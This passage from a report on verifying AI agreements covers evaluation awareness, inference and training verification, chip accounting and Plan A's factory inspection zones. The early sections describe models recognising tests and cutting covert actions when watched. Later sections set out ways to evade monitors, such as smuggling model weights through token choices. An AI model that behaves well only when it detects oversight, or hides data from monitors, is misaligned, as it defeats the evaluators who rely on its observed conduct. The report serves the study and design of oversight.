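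A security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* predicts the same trouble at Anthropic: "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." That is true if an audit means reading everything, but six people can examine a random sample or follow one incident closely, as long as they report how much they left unread.

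### Models that recognise a test

Evaluators also have a problem that inspectors of missiles and vaccines never faced. A model can detect signs that it is being tested and behave better because of them, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Unlike a plant that cleans up before an announced visit, a model needs no warning, because an artificial scenario may be enough to reveal the test.

Sometimes the model's chain of thought mentions the possibility of a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark among the models that have done this. Such a remark does not prove that the suspicion changed what the model did. To find out, Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model and let it continue:

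- When they removed reasoning about being in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%.
- When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, this is good evidence that awareness affected behaviour. An ordinary test would have shown only a little over half as many covert actions as occurred when the researchers removed the awareness. Outside evaluators normally cannot run this experiment, because it requires permission to edit the model's reasoning.

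Later models may recognise tests without mentioning it. Researchers checked the activations of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer, for signs that it knew it was being tested. They found signs of unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model wrote down its awareness in 0.8%. Using another Anthropic method, which translates activations into written explanations, researchers found signs of awareness 16% of the time, though the model never mentioned a test.

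This makes it hard to interpret a fall in how often a model mentions that it might be in a test. Forkast reports that when Apollo tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for an earlier GPT-5.5 checkpoint. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests or only mentioned them less often. Apollo found no evidence that it posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with. That result is reassuring, but it would be more so if the model could not recognise a test.

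The rule for random checks helps to show how much this matters. Suppose evaluators run n tests and see no misbehaviour, but the model recognised a share r of them and behaved well for that reason. Only (1 − r) × n tests are then informative, and the upper limit on the rate of misbehaviour, at 95% confidence, becomes:

3 / ((1 − r) × n)

With 3,000 clean tests and no recognition, the limit is 0.1%. It rises to only 0.12% if r is 16%, and to about 0.18% if r is 43%. These increases are small, but they assume that recognition is random, which it probably isn't. A test that offers an unusually easy chance to cheat may also look unusually artificial, so the model might recognise the tests that matter most. If it recognised all of those, the 3,000 clean results would be almost no evidence of how it would behave when it had a real chance to cheat.

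Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to have the tools that developers use. Anthropic, for instance, suppressed the internal patterns associated with evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and certain kinds of misaligned behaviour then increased somewhat. Outsiders can repeat such an experiment only if the company lets them change the model's activations as it runs.

### Why watching ordinary work helps

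Embedded evaluators can also watch a model do its normal job, where there is no artificial scenario for it to recognise. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that some staff using a model built for long tasks saw failures that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and added monitoring that follows a task from start to finish.

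Longer observation also catches rarer events. If a model misbehaves in one task out of 10,000, 300 tests have about a 3% chance of including a case, while a record of 30,000 ordinary tasks has a 95% chance. Evaluators who are present during training can also find out when a model began to misbehave. Apollo Research argues that tests of the finished model are not enough to assess scheming, and that outsiders should examine intermediate checkpoints, rewards and how the developer responded to warning signs. Observers at a factory can do something close to this during handover.

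None of this establishes how a model behaves when nobody is watching. A model doing ordinary work inside an AI company may have plenty of evidence that someone logs what it does. If it behaves well for that reason, the monitoring is useful, but the evaluators have learned little about what it would do without monitoring. The model may also never encounter a situation in which it would misbehave during four months of routine coding. And when the company trains a new version, observations of the old one become less relevant, as a baseline does after a factory changes its machines.

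The 95% chance also depends on someone recognising the bad case among 30,000 records. At that volume, the reader will usually be another AI system. If that system misses half of the bad cases, the chance of finding one falls to about 78%, and it may miss far more if the model has learned to make misconduct look routine. Evaluators can measure the miss rate by planting known bad examples among the records and counting how many the AI reader finds, as inspectors at Rokkasho check a detector with a sealed source, but they can't plant examples of a kind of deception that nobody has thought of.

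## Proposals for checking what an AI data centre computes

Embedded evaluators can test a model thoroughly without knowing whether the company's data centres run that model or another one. Suppose an owner declares that it uses a data centre only to answer customers' requests with approved models, and not to train new ones. An outside party would have to check the answers the site sends out and also rule out training that leaves no trace in them.

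A visitor cannot tell what an AI data centre is computing by looking at the racks. The same chips can run a model for customers in the morning and train one in the afternoon, and they look the same doing both. A model is a set of files, so the operator can replace it without touching the hardware. Control-room screens show only what the owner's software reports, and at the Natanz enrichment plant such screens showed false readings.

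Companies may already be serving a different model from the one they advertise. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that an earlier study tested 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models and found 11 whose outputs did not statistically match the original model's. Some mismatches may be honest mistakes, but companies can also save money by running a smaller or compressed model.

### From a copied signal to a verdict

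*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed proposal. All traffic between the chips and the outside world would have to pass through a gateway, much as missiles had to pass the gate check at Votkinsk.

The gateway relies on optical splitters and hashes. A passive optical splitter divides the light in a fibre so that two parties receive the same signal, and it has no electronics that either side could program. A hash is a short fingerprint of data. Anyone with the data can recompute the hash, but the hash does not reveal the data. Changing a single character of the data produces a completely different hash.

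With "the verifier" meaning the outside party, a check would work as follows:

1. The owner routes every data cable through the gateway, preferably at a point where the traffic is no longer encrypted.
2. The gateway overwrites the parts of each data packet's header that could carry a hidden message, and releases the packets on a fixed schedule. If it needs random numbers, each side commits to its own before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines them.
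3. The verifier's machine in the gateway computes hashes of the contents and sends out only the hashes.
4. The owner stores the contents, with a list of which requests and answers each stretch of traffic contains.
5. Later, the verifier picks some of the hashes at random. The owner loads the matching data and the model into computers in a sealed room.
6. These computers recompute the hash to confirm that the data are the original ones. They then run the model again on the same request, compare the answers, and check that the model is on the approved list.
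7. Only a verdict leaves the room.

The hashes commit the owner to its records before the random draw. The verifier can also check old traffic later with better software, as long as the owner is still required to keep the data.

### Leaks through the verifier's equipment

An owner might reasonably refuse to let a rival's machine read its customers' messages. Cankaya and colleagues therefore put another splitter on the line that carries the hashes out, which gives the owner a copy of everything the verifier receives. The owner can then recompute each hash and confirm that nothing else has left. The verifier's machine could still hide a message in the timing of the hashes, so one of the owner's devices forwards them at controlled times. The verifier uses a further splitter to check that this device has not changed the hashes.

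The owner sees exactly what the other side learns, just as the escort at Votkinsk read the same tape measure as the inspector. Each side needs to trust only its own electronics. This matters because, as Cankaya and colleagues point out, no single technique can assure two capable rivals that a chip contains no hidden changes made during its design or manufacture.

The sealed room is harder to protect because the verifier's computers there would handle the model itself, and even a small leak could be serious. A rigged machine could also leak information through its verdicts, by reporting false failures as a code. The two sides would have to agree how many unexplained failures to accept before investigating the machine. But the room should be much easier to guard than the data centre because it needs far less hardware.

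### What 300 or 10,000 checks a day establish

If 300 checks in a day find no violations, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that less than 1% of that day's answers break the rules. With 10,000 clean checks, the limit falls to 0.03%. In a similar example from Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of catching an owner who misreports 0.1% of its records.

These limits are the same for a data centre of any size, so random checks take relatively little work at a large site. But a larger site can produce more bad answers without exceeding the limits. At a hypothetical site that produces ten billion answers a day, 1% is 100 million answers and 0.03% is three million. An owner would struggle to offer a banned model to the general public without being caught, but a small team could easily get a few thousand answers from it unnoticed.

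Over a month, 300 checks a day add up to 9,000, which lowers the limit to about 0.03% if the owner cheats at a steady rate. If the owner cheats on only one day, only that day's 300 checks can catch it.

The rule covers only answers that pass through the gateway. If the owner secretly trains a model and keeps it inside, there is no answer to sample. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that the gateway does not directly prevent hidden work and mainly makes it hard to get the results out.

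### Getting the same answer twice

Repeating a computation is a useful check only if an honest owner would get the same answer again. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It scores every possible token, then usually picks one of the likely ones at random. If the owner records the seed (the number used to generate the random choices), the verifier can reproduce those choices.

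The scores themselves are harder to reproduce. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a long sum can change the total. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. The order in which an AI chip adds depends on the type of chip and how many requests it is handling at once. In one experiment, a large model received the same prompt 1,000 times with random choice switched off and still produced 80 different answers.

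*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), which describes that experiment, also presents a test that tolerates such differences. The verifier feeds the finished answer through the model in one pass, which is typically three to five times faster than generating it. At each position, the verifier works out which token it would have chosen with the same seed. More than 98% of tokens match exactly. Where they differ, the verifier measures how far the owner's token fell short of its own choice, and averages this score over many tokens.

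The researchers deliberately introduced faults into three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. They measured detection by AUC, on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance, and allowed a false-alarm rate of at most 1%.

- When they compressed the model's parameters to four bits each, the test detected it almost perfectly (an AUC above 0.999) within 300 tokens, or roughly a page of text.
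- Compressing only the model's working memory usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.
- With the 30-billion-parameter model, the test could not reliably detect the smallest faults when honest operators used a mixture of chips. One of these was a slight increase in how randomly the model chose its tokens. When the verifier used the same chips and software as the operator, a few thousand tokens were enough.

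The last result is a good reason to use the same type of chip in the sealed room as in the data centre. It is less clear how the test would perform against a determined government. The researchers tried one simple evasion, which defeated a cruder test but not theirs, and the other faults resembled bugs and cost-cutting. The largest AI models are also much bigger than the ones in the experiment.

### Cheating that stays within normal error

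If the verifier accepts small differences, an owner could hide data in ordinary answers by choosing between acceptable tokens according to a secret code. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies this as a way to steal a model. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the paper's check cut the hidden data to under 0.5% of what the answers could otherwise carry. A thief who needed one day to smuggle out a model without the check would need more than 200 days with it.

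But a larger site sends out more text, so the same percentage allows more hidden data. Cankaya and colleagues apply this result to a data centre with 200,000 chips working at full capacity, and find that it could still leak a very large model in under three days. This is a worst case, in which the owner manipulates every answer, but it shows that the gateway alone would not reliably stop the owner from sending out a secretly trained model.

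The best remedy is to remove the tolerance for differences in results. Cankaya and colleagues cite software that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2026, which apparently makes a large commercial model give identical results each time with little loss of speed. If the owner also records the software version and how requests were grouped, the verifier can treat every difference as a fault.

### Alarms that nobody can explain

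A verifier cannot tell from a failed check alone what caused it. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and sometimes made its models answer English prompts with Thai or Chinese characters. A verifier would have seen many failed checks even though no one was cheating. Treating each one as a violation would repeat the mistake outsiders made with the gaps in Iraq's accounts.

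Rinberg and colleagues' paper gives a false-alarm rate below 1% in its summary but 0.01% in its introduction. If the rate applied to each check, 10,000 checks a day would produce up to 100 false alarms at the first rate and about one at the second. Investigators could follow up one false alarm a day, but with 100 they would probably start to ignore alarms.

Even one false alarm a day can hide a small amount of cheating. Over a month the verifier would expect about 30 false alarms, give or take five or six. An owner that cheated on 0.1% of answers would add about 300 alarms, which would stand out. Cheating on 0.003% would add only nine, which could easily be chance. The 3/n rule no longer applies in its simple form, because it assumes that no check raises an alarm.

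Before monitoring begins, the two sides can hold a trial period to measure how often honest computations fail the checks. They can then agree on what follows a failure, for example a second run on identical chips, then a review by a neutral laboratory, then a visit by human investigators. Missing records should count as failed checks, since an owner could otherwise blame a broken disk whenever the verifier picked an output the owner wanted to hide.

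### Why training is harder to check

Many agreements would allow some training, and the verifier would then have to check that the owner trained the model as declared. Training consists of many steps, each of which adjusts the model slightly. To repeat step 5,000, the verifier needs the exact state of the model after step 4,999, including the training software's internal values and its position in the data. Owners save this state only at intervals. If they save it every 100 steps, the verifier has to repeat about 50 steps on average to check one random step, though this checks the other repeated steps too.

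Each step also takes much more computation than an answer. If 100,000 chips complete a step in ten seconds, 100 of the same chips in a sealed room would take almost three hours to repeat it.

Exact repetition does work on a small scale. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, reproduced 2,100 steps of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) bit for bit, using models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters from scratch so that anyone could repeat any step on different hardware, even an ordinary computer. They made every machine add numbers in the same order, which slows the computation somewhat. Repeating the whole run on one machine is infeasible, so they want many volunteers to check a few steps each. This is a good solution for a public model, but a company with secret training data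 could not use it.

Sampling is also weaker for training. If one step out of 200 is bad and the verifier checks ten at random, the chance of catching it is 5%. With ten bad steps, the chance of catching at least one rises only to 41%. A few bad answers among billions may not matter, but Donaghy and colleagues point out that a few pieces of training data can be enough to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a secret phrase.

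Xia and colleagues ranked training steps by unusual changes in the records and checked the strangest ones more often. This cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests where the cheat had changed the size of the adjustments. When the cheat had skipped adjustments, the records looked normal and the audit took 38% longer than with random checks. The researchers also knew where the bad steps were when they decided how many to check, which a real verifier would not. Even a perfect repetition of the training shows only that the owner used the declared data, which may themselves be harmful.

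### Accounting for every chip-hour

To show that a site trains no new models, the owner has to account for what its chips were doing all day. The principle is the same as for a material balance:

unverified chip-hours = chips × hours − chip-hours of verified work

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) suggests how much unverified computation would be too much. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of AI more capable than humans. Its draft treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22.

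Suppose a chip like Nvidia's H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, a plausible figure. A training run of 10^24 operations then takes about 700,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 50,000 such chips has 1.2 million chip-hours a day and could finish the run in 14 hours. If 1% of its chip-hours were unverified, it could complete the run in those hours alone in about 58 days, or in about 19 months if 0.1% were unverified. The owner would therefore have to account for well over 99% of chip time. This is difficult because chips often sit idle waiting for data or customers, and an owner could claim that chips were idle when they were training.

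Power meters could test such claims, since a busy chip uses more electricity than an idle one. In an earlier MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think it would probably be difficult to tell training from other work by power use alone if the owner is trying to hide it. They think it might be feasible if the owner let the verifier see its code for a while to learn the pattern of power use for each kind of work.

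They are more optimistic about limiting the connections between chips. Chips training a model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while an answer to a customer is only a little text. An owner could therefore divide the site into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. But researchers are finding ways to train with less communication, so a limit that is safe today may not be in a few years.

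### Counting chips and looking for hidden rooms

This accounting depends on knowing how many chips the site has. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. This would require access to the site but no new technology. Scher and colleagues would initially give inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips, because they think reliable monitoring probably requires it.

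Chips fail often enough to keep resident inspectors busy. Cankaya and colleagues use figures from Meta to estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours, or about 24 a day at a site with 50,000 chips. Inspectors would have to verify the scrapped hardware, as with Iran's centrifuges, and record the serial number of each replacement.

A hidden room full of chips would need power, cooling and a data cable. During construction, observers could trace all three from end to end and scan the building, as inspectors did at Rokkasho. After that, inspectors could use the site's power consumption to check roughly for undeclared chips. Suppose each of 50,000 declared chips uses 1.7 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, for a total of 85 megawatts. If the site draws 100 megawatts, the other 15 could run almost 9,000 more chips. But if the calculation is uncertain by 2%, about 1,000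 chips could go unnoticed. Power readings can reveal a large hidden hall, but inspectors would have to search for a small room.

A hidden room with its own cable would also defeat the gateway. The cryptography therefore depends on physical inspection for secret connections, including radio and signals sent through the power lines. Cankaya and colleagues assume that someone guards the building against these, but leave that problem to others.

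### Undeclared data centres

An owner could obey every rule at the monitored site and train its model in another building. The gateway does not protect against this. The usual proposal is to track the chips from the factory onwards, because few companies can make them, whereas a data centre can be almost anywhere. Scher and Thiergart expect this to work better than searching for secret data centres.

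The MIRI draft treaty would ban any group of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. On the assumptions used above, they would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and five years to reach 10^24, so the limit is strict enough for a single group of that size. A thousand hidden chips could reach 10^24 in a month. Many small groups of chips could also work together over the internet, so counting the chips in each building is not enough.

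Tracking new chips does not locate those already sold, so the draft treaty relies on company reports, sales records, electricity use, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and challenge inspections (visits to suspect sites that the verifier can demand) to find them. The total chip count would still be wrong if a government had helped its companies hide chips from the start.

### Which parts exist now

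The proposals combine ordinary equipment with technology that nobody has yet built.

| Part | What exists now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and cameras | Inspectors could start as soon as they had access | A reliable total of the chips already sold |
| Power readings | Ordinary meters | Tamper-proof installation, and good estimates of how much power each kind of work should use |
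| Slow connections between groups of chips | Mostly standard network equipment | Limits that still work as training methods change |
| Gateway with splitters and hashes | The separate components | A working device that specialists have tried to defeat |
| Repeating answers | Tests on models with up to 30 billion parameters | Tests on the largest models against a determined cheat |
| Repeating training | Exact repetition on small models | A practical method for the largest training runs |
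| Sealed room | Designs | Computers that both sides accept as secure |

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration gateway to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Their software simulation handled 39 megabits a second, while one typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,600 times as much. They point to other groups' hardware that has processed traffic at that speed, so closing the gap is probably an engineering problem. The sealed room seems further from being built, because it needs powerful computers that two rivals would both trust with their secrets.

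Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that states could not yet verify rules about data-centre computation, but could do so after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart also thought most methods were years from ready. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six layers of verification, three of them technical: security features in the chips, taps on the network, and sensors such as power meters. They expect that a cheat could get around these three until research has advanced considerably. The three reports share some authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

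The other three layers are whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies, which all rely on people. Baker and colleagues consider these the closest to ready because they need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Automation would probably reduce the number who know, which would weaken the layers that are available first. Scher and Thiergart argue that more physical access can often make up for missing technology. If states wanted an agreement before the gateway and the sealed room were ready, they would probably have to start with inspectors who live at the site, count chips and trace cables.

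## The proposal for monitored zones of AI-run factories, with a worked example

Inspectors of data centres can start from a rough count of AI chips because only a few companies make them. Factory inspectors have no such starting point, because thousands of suppliers sell motors and steel, and a plant full of robots can change its product by loading new programs.

The main proposal for monitoring AI-run factories is part of *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), a much larger plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. The plan is a year-by-year story in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development, so that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction".

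### Why Plan A would confine AI-run industry to zones

In the story, AI-run industry could grow much faster in one country than in another. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text, gives an example in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). If the American and Chinese economies started out equal, and the American one grew by 150% a year and the Chinese one by 100%, the American economy would be about nine times as large as the Chinese one after ten years. China would have good reason to fear this. Someone could also use the technology behind a cancer cure to make a biological weapon. The countries therefore agree to restrict AI-assisted growth to special economic zones, which all parties monitor heavily.

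They also agree to cap growth in the production of robots and computing power at a factor of four each year. In 2032 the American caps are 80 million robots and computing power equal to five billion Nvidia H100 chips. A company needs a permit for each robot, and demand pushes the price of a permit to around $200,000.

On these figures, an owner who hid 1,000 robots would save about $200 million in permits, and inspectors who missed 1% of the robots would miss 800,000. If the number of robots quadruples each year, it doubles every six months, so a baseline finished in January would cover at most half of the zone's robots by July.

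In the story, the American economy grows by about 85% a year in the early 2030s, but actual growth may be much slower. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers the economic projections too optimistic, though he thinks the plan would still make sense with less dramatic growth. Slower growth would also make the inspectors' work easier.

A cap also has to define what counts as one unit. A machine with four arms might need one permit or four, and owners would build whichever design needed fewer permits. Computer chips raise a similar problem, as Alexander acknowledges in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. If consumer hardware production grew enough, someone could collect a dangerous amount of it without attracting attention. Plan A suggests that if production were on track to roughly double from today's level, governments might have to cap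 consumer chips too, or have them redesigned so they couldn't be used to train AI.

Zones would still simplify inspection, because an AI-run factory outside a zone would break the agreement whatever it made, so inspectors wouldn't have to work out what that was. But they would have to show that AI ran it, and many real plants are run partly by AI and partly by people, like Xiaomi's phone plant, where people supervise from a control room. The monitored data centres might help, since the AI running a hidden factory would need chips somewhere. Plan A expects to locate 98.5% of existing chips. However, running one small factory may take very few chips, so the remaining 1.5% would probably be enough to run many such factories.

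### What the plan says about inspection

Plan A gives the most detail on inspecting data centres and chip factories. Auditors from the other side check that the monitoring devices in a data centre are in place and that nobody has tampered with them. Other auditors work in the chip factories and check that every new chip goes to a monitored site.

The factory zones would have similar transparency and monitoring, but observers there would need other methods, because a device that monitors a chip's computation does not show what a robot arm builds. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an interview with Kokotajlo, puts the initial monitoring hardware at less than $10 billion and the extra cost of each new data centre at perhaps 0.1–1%. These figures do not include observers who count parts in factories, so they would need a separate budget.

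Some of the work on data centres has also barely begun. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that, by the project's own assessment, core work on physical inspection, accurate reporting and large-scale monitoring is not started or not on track. He doubts that governments could get from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years, as they do in the story. His doubt seems even more justified for factories, because every industry would need its own procedures.

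### A hypothetical drone plant

Suppose an AI-run plant in a zone declares that it makes 10,000 survey drones a month, each with four motors (all figures here are invented). The agreement bans armed drones and any output above the declared number.

| Motors in one month | Number |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 6,000 |
| Received | 41,200 |
| Shipped in drones | 40,000 |
| Reported as scrap | 400 |
| Closing stock | 6,200 |

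The material balance, which UNSCOM used for growth medium in Iraq, gives:

6,000 + 41,200 − 40,000 − 400 − 6,200 = 600 motors unaccounted for

That is enough for 150 drones. But suppose the AI operator reports 1,000 scrapped motors instead of 400:

6,000 + 41,200 − 40,000 − 1,000 − 6,200 = 0

The gap is gone, but the same 600 motors are still missing. The operator only had to change one number in its own database, and a scrap rate of 2.5% may look normal. Observers therefore have to hold the scrap themselves. A robot could drop each rejected motor into a locked bin, and an observer would empty the bin, count the motors, compare their serial numbers with the supplier's list, and destroy them. She should also take a few apart, since the operator could fill the bin with empty housings and keep the real motors.

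The other figures also need to be checked independently of the operator. An observer who counts deliveries at the gate does not have to rely on the operator for receipts. But if the plant makes its own motors, she has to count an earlier input, such as magnets. In a zone full of AI-run factories, the plant and its motor supplier may also have the same owner, in which case the supplier's sales records would not be independent evidence.

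Even a real gap of 600 motors may have an innocent cause. It is about 1.5% of the month's deliveries, and someone may have miscounted a pallet. Observers can check by drawing up a balance for another part. Each drone also needs a flight controller, the small computer that steers it, and if 150 of those are missing too, a miscount becomes much less likely. Observers can also wait a month, because random counting errors should sometimes produce a surplus, while continued diversion will keep producing a shortage. Unlike plutonium in a pipe, motors can have serial numbers, so observers can eventually identify the 600 missing motors.

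### Checks at the gate

The balance can reveal extra drones but not substitutes. If the plant replaced 150 survey drones with armed ones, each would still have four motors, and the balance would show no discrepancy. Observers would have to open crates to find the armed drones.

This example assumes that each crate holds one drone and that the armed version has a visible extra part. According to the formula for random checks, opening 60 of the 10,000 crates has about a 95% chance of catching a violation that affects 5% of them. But 150 crates are only 1.5% of the total, so opening 60 has about a 60% chance of finding at least one of those. Observers would have to open about 200 crates to raise the chance to 95%.

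The work is manageable. If each crate takes 20 minutes, opening 60 a month takes 20 hours and opening 200 takes about 67. If the plant shipped 150 armed drones every month, observers who opened 60 crates a month would have a 93% chance of finding at least one within three months. They can also weigh every crate on their own scale, which would quickly reveal a second drone in the box but might not reveal a light extra part.

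A gate check is less secure at this plant than it was at Votkinsk. A missile had to leave on a railcar, but a finished drone can fly over the fence at night. The plant would also have a legitimate reason to fly drones, to test them. It would therefore need a rule about take-offs, in contrast to the Votkinsk rules, which limited landings. Observers could count test flights out and back, and keep the batteries in a locked store until the drones reach the gate.

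### When the armed version differs only in software

Now suppose the armed drone has no extra part. The survey drone already carries a camera and can recognise crops and power lines. Different software lets it recognise vehicles and fly into them. Someone else can add explosives later, far from the plant.

Even if every drone had the wrong software, the motor count and the crate weights would be correct. An observer could open every crate and find what looked like 10,000 ordinary survey drones.

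The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed inspecting both the code and the hardware of systems that contain AI. At the drone plant, such an inspection might work as follows:

1. Before handover, inspectors read the parts of the code that decide what the drone may approach without a human command. The owner can keep unrelated code secret.
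2. They watch the owner turn this code into the program that goes into the drones, and record a hash of the program.
3. At the gate, they read the memory of randomly chosen drones and compare the hashes.
4. They check the circuit boards for memory or chips that are missing from the drawings, since these could hold a second program.

If 60 drones all have the right hash, observers can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the drones left the factory with a different program. They should read the memory chip directly, because a drone with altered software could report the old hash when asked.

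This would be a big improvement on counting motors, but it has limits. The object-recognition software is probably a neural network, made of millions of numbers instead of readable rules. Inspectors can test what it recognises, but a network that can spot vehicles for a traffic survey can also spot them for an attack. The code around the network would reveal more, because it determines what the drone does after it recognises something.

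The owner can also install new software after the drone has left. One defence is a chip that runs only programs signed by both the owner and the inspectorate. Every bug fix would then need a second signature, which owners would resent, and the army could still replace the whole flight controller. Replacement would at least require another 10,000 flight controllers, which inspectors can count.

Beyond that point, inspecting the factory is not enough, and inspectors would have to follow the drones to their users, as American inspectors reportedly did with missiles from Votkinsk. They could pick 60 serial numbers a year after delivery and ask the buyers to produce the drones. This would work with a few large customers but would be difficult with thousands of farmers. RAND found much the same problem with robots in general, in that policymakers have no straightforward way to limit risky combinations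 of AI and robot capabilities without economic costs.

### What to record before the AI takes over

Software matters as much inside the factory, so the baseline has to include what the machines can do and what instructions they have.

| What observers record before handover | Later change that requires a new record |
|---|---|
| A scan of the rooms, exits, power lines and data cables | Any new door, wall, cable or extension |
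| Each machine's serial number, tools and top speed | A new type of machine or tool, or a higher top speed |
| Their own count of motors, flight controllers and scrap | Any gap in the record from seals and cameras |
| Power, time, scrap and crate weight per drone in a reference run | A new drone model, or a lasting shift in any of these figures |
| Hashes of the drone software and the robots' programs | Any update |
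| The AI operator's version, and which machines, doors and records it controls | A new version, or control over anything else |
| Names of suppliers and buyers, and their agreement to share figures | A new supplier, especially one with the same owner |
| Interviews with departing staff | None is possible later, so observers should keep full recordings |

Owners would not tolerate a full inspection after each of these changes. If the AI operator adjusted the robots' programs every night, observers would need 30 new baselines a month. Observers could sort changes by what each one makes possible. For a small adjustment, such as a slightly faster weld, the operator would only need to submit the new hash in advance and keep a copy of the program. A program that lets a robot use a new tool should lead to a short reference run, and a new room should lead to a visit before anyone closes the walls.

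The sorting depends on honest descriptions, and an operator might describe a major change as a small adjustment. Observers can check for this by choosing a few "small" changes at random each month, running the stored program for each one on a robot and watching what the robot does.

Installing a new version of the AI operator is also a handover. The new version may schedule work differently, which would change the plant's power use and scrap rate for innocent reasons. Observers could ask for the old version to run the plant for a day and the new one to run it the next, with the same orders and parts. Any difference should then come mainly from the operator. If the owner replaces the AI every few weeks, observers would have to repeat this test so often that they might prefer a rule limiting replacements to, say, four a year.

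### Deciding what the missing motors mean

If the 600 motors never turn up, somebody has to decide whether the owner has broken the agreement. It is unclear who would make that decision under Plan A.

The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the plan has no agreed procedure for settling disputes between governments. In one scene from the story, American and Chinese officials disagree about a new training method until their presidents "bargain and threaten" over the phone. The plan's ultimate sanction is for each side to destroy the other's computing power. For example, new American data centres might be in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada, where each side could destroy the other's without starting a world war. This might deter a government from racing to superintelligence, but no government would use it in a dispute over 600 motors.

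Kokotajlo replied that his group had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better procedure. He also thinks that transparency and deterrence would improve on the present situation even if governments had to improvise case by case. That is a fair defence of the plan as a whole, but factory zones would produce small disputes constantly. If a zone had 10,000 plants and 1% reported an unexplained gap each month, inspectors would have 100 new cases to resolve, far too many for presidents to handle.

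The two sides could agree on a scale of responses before handover. At the drone plant, a gap of more than 100 motors might require the owner to allow a full recount within two days. If the gap remained after a week, observers could search the plant, and no crates would leave until they had finished. A repeated gap would go to a panel with a neutral chair. These rules would be crude, but the owner would know the consequences of a gap in advance, and observers could get a recount without accusing anyone of cheating.

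Plan A aims for a "trustless" agreement, which would work even if each side expected the other to cheat. In a related criticism, Friedman argues that the parties would still have to trust the original declarations, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the bodies that settle disputes. He is right, although some of this trust is easier to reduce than the rest. Observers who count the opening stock themselves don't have to trust the declaration, but they can't determine by measurement whether a drone with a vehicle-recognition network counts as armed.

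### Whether governments would accept inspectors

Plan A's designers put the chance that it or something like it will happen at 5–20%, according to 80,000 Hours. Friedman reports that their individual estimates range from 3% to 15%, and that they see a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

Kokotajlo expects China to want a deal because it is behind in AI. The essay on the deal treats this as less certain, since the American lead in AI models is only about eight months and China leads in industrial robots, computer-controlled machine tools and small drones. This matters particularly for the zones, because foreign inspectors in a Chinese drone plant would see some of the best manufacturing in the world, while China might learn much less from visiting American plants. Even if China accepted inspections in data centres, where it has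 more to gain, it might refuse them in factories. Shrouding machines would help, but the secret the owner wants to protect may be how a robot assembles a drone.

The same essay objects that monitored data centres would let governments read almost everything people ask AI systems. Kokotajlo answers that all the alternatives except a complete shutdown of AI development would be worse for privacy, and that Plan A would still work if far more customer requests stayed private. The objection is weaker for factories, because counting motors reveals little about anyone's private life, though following drones to their buyers would reveal more.

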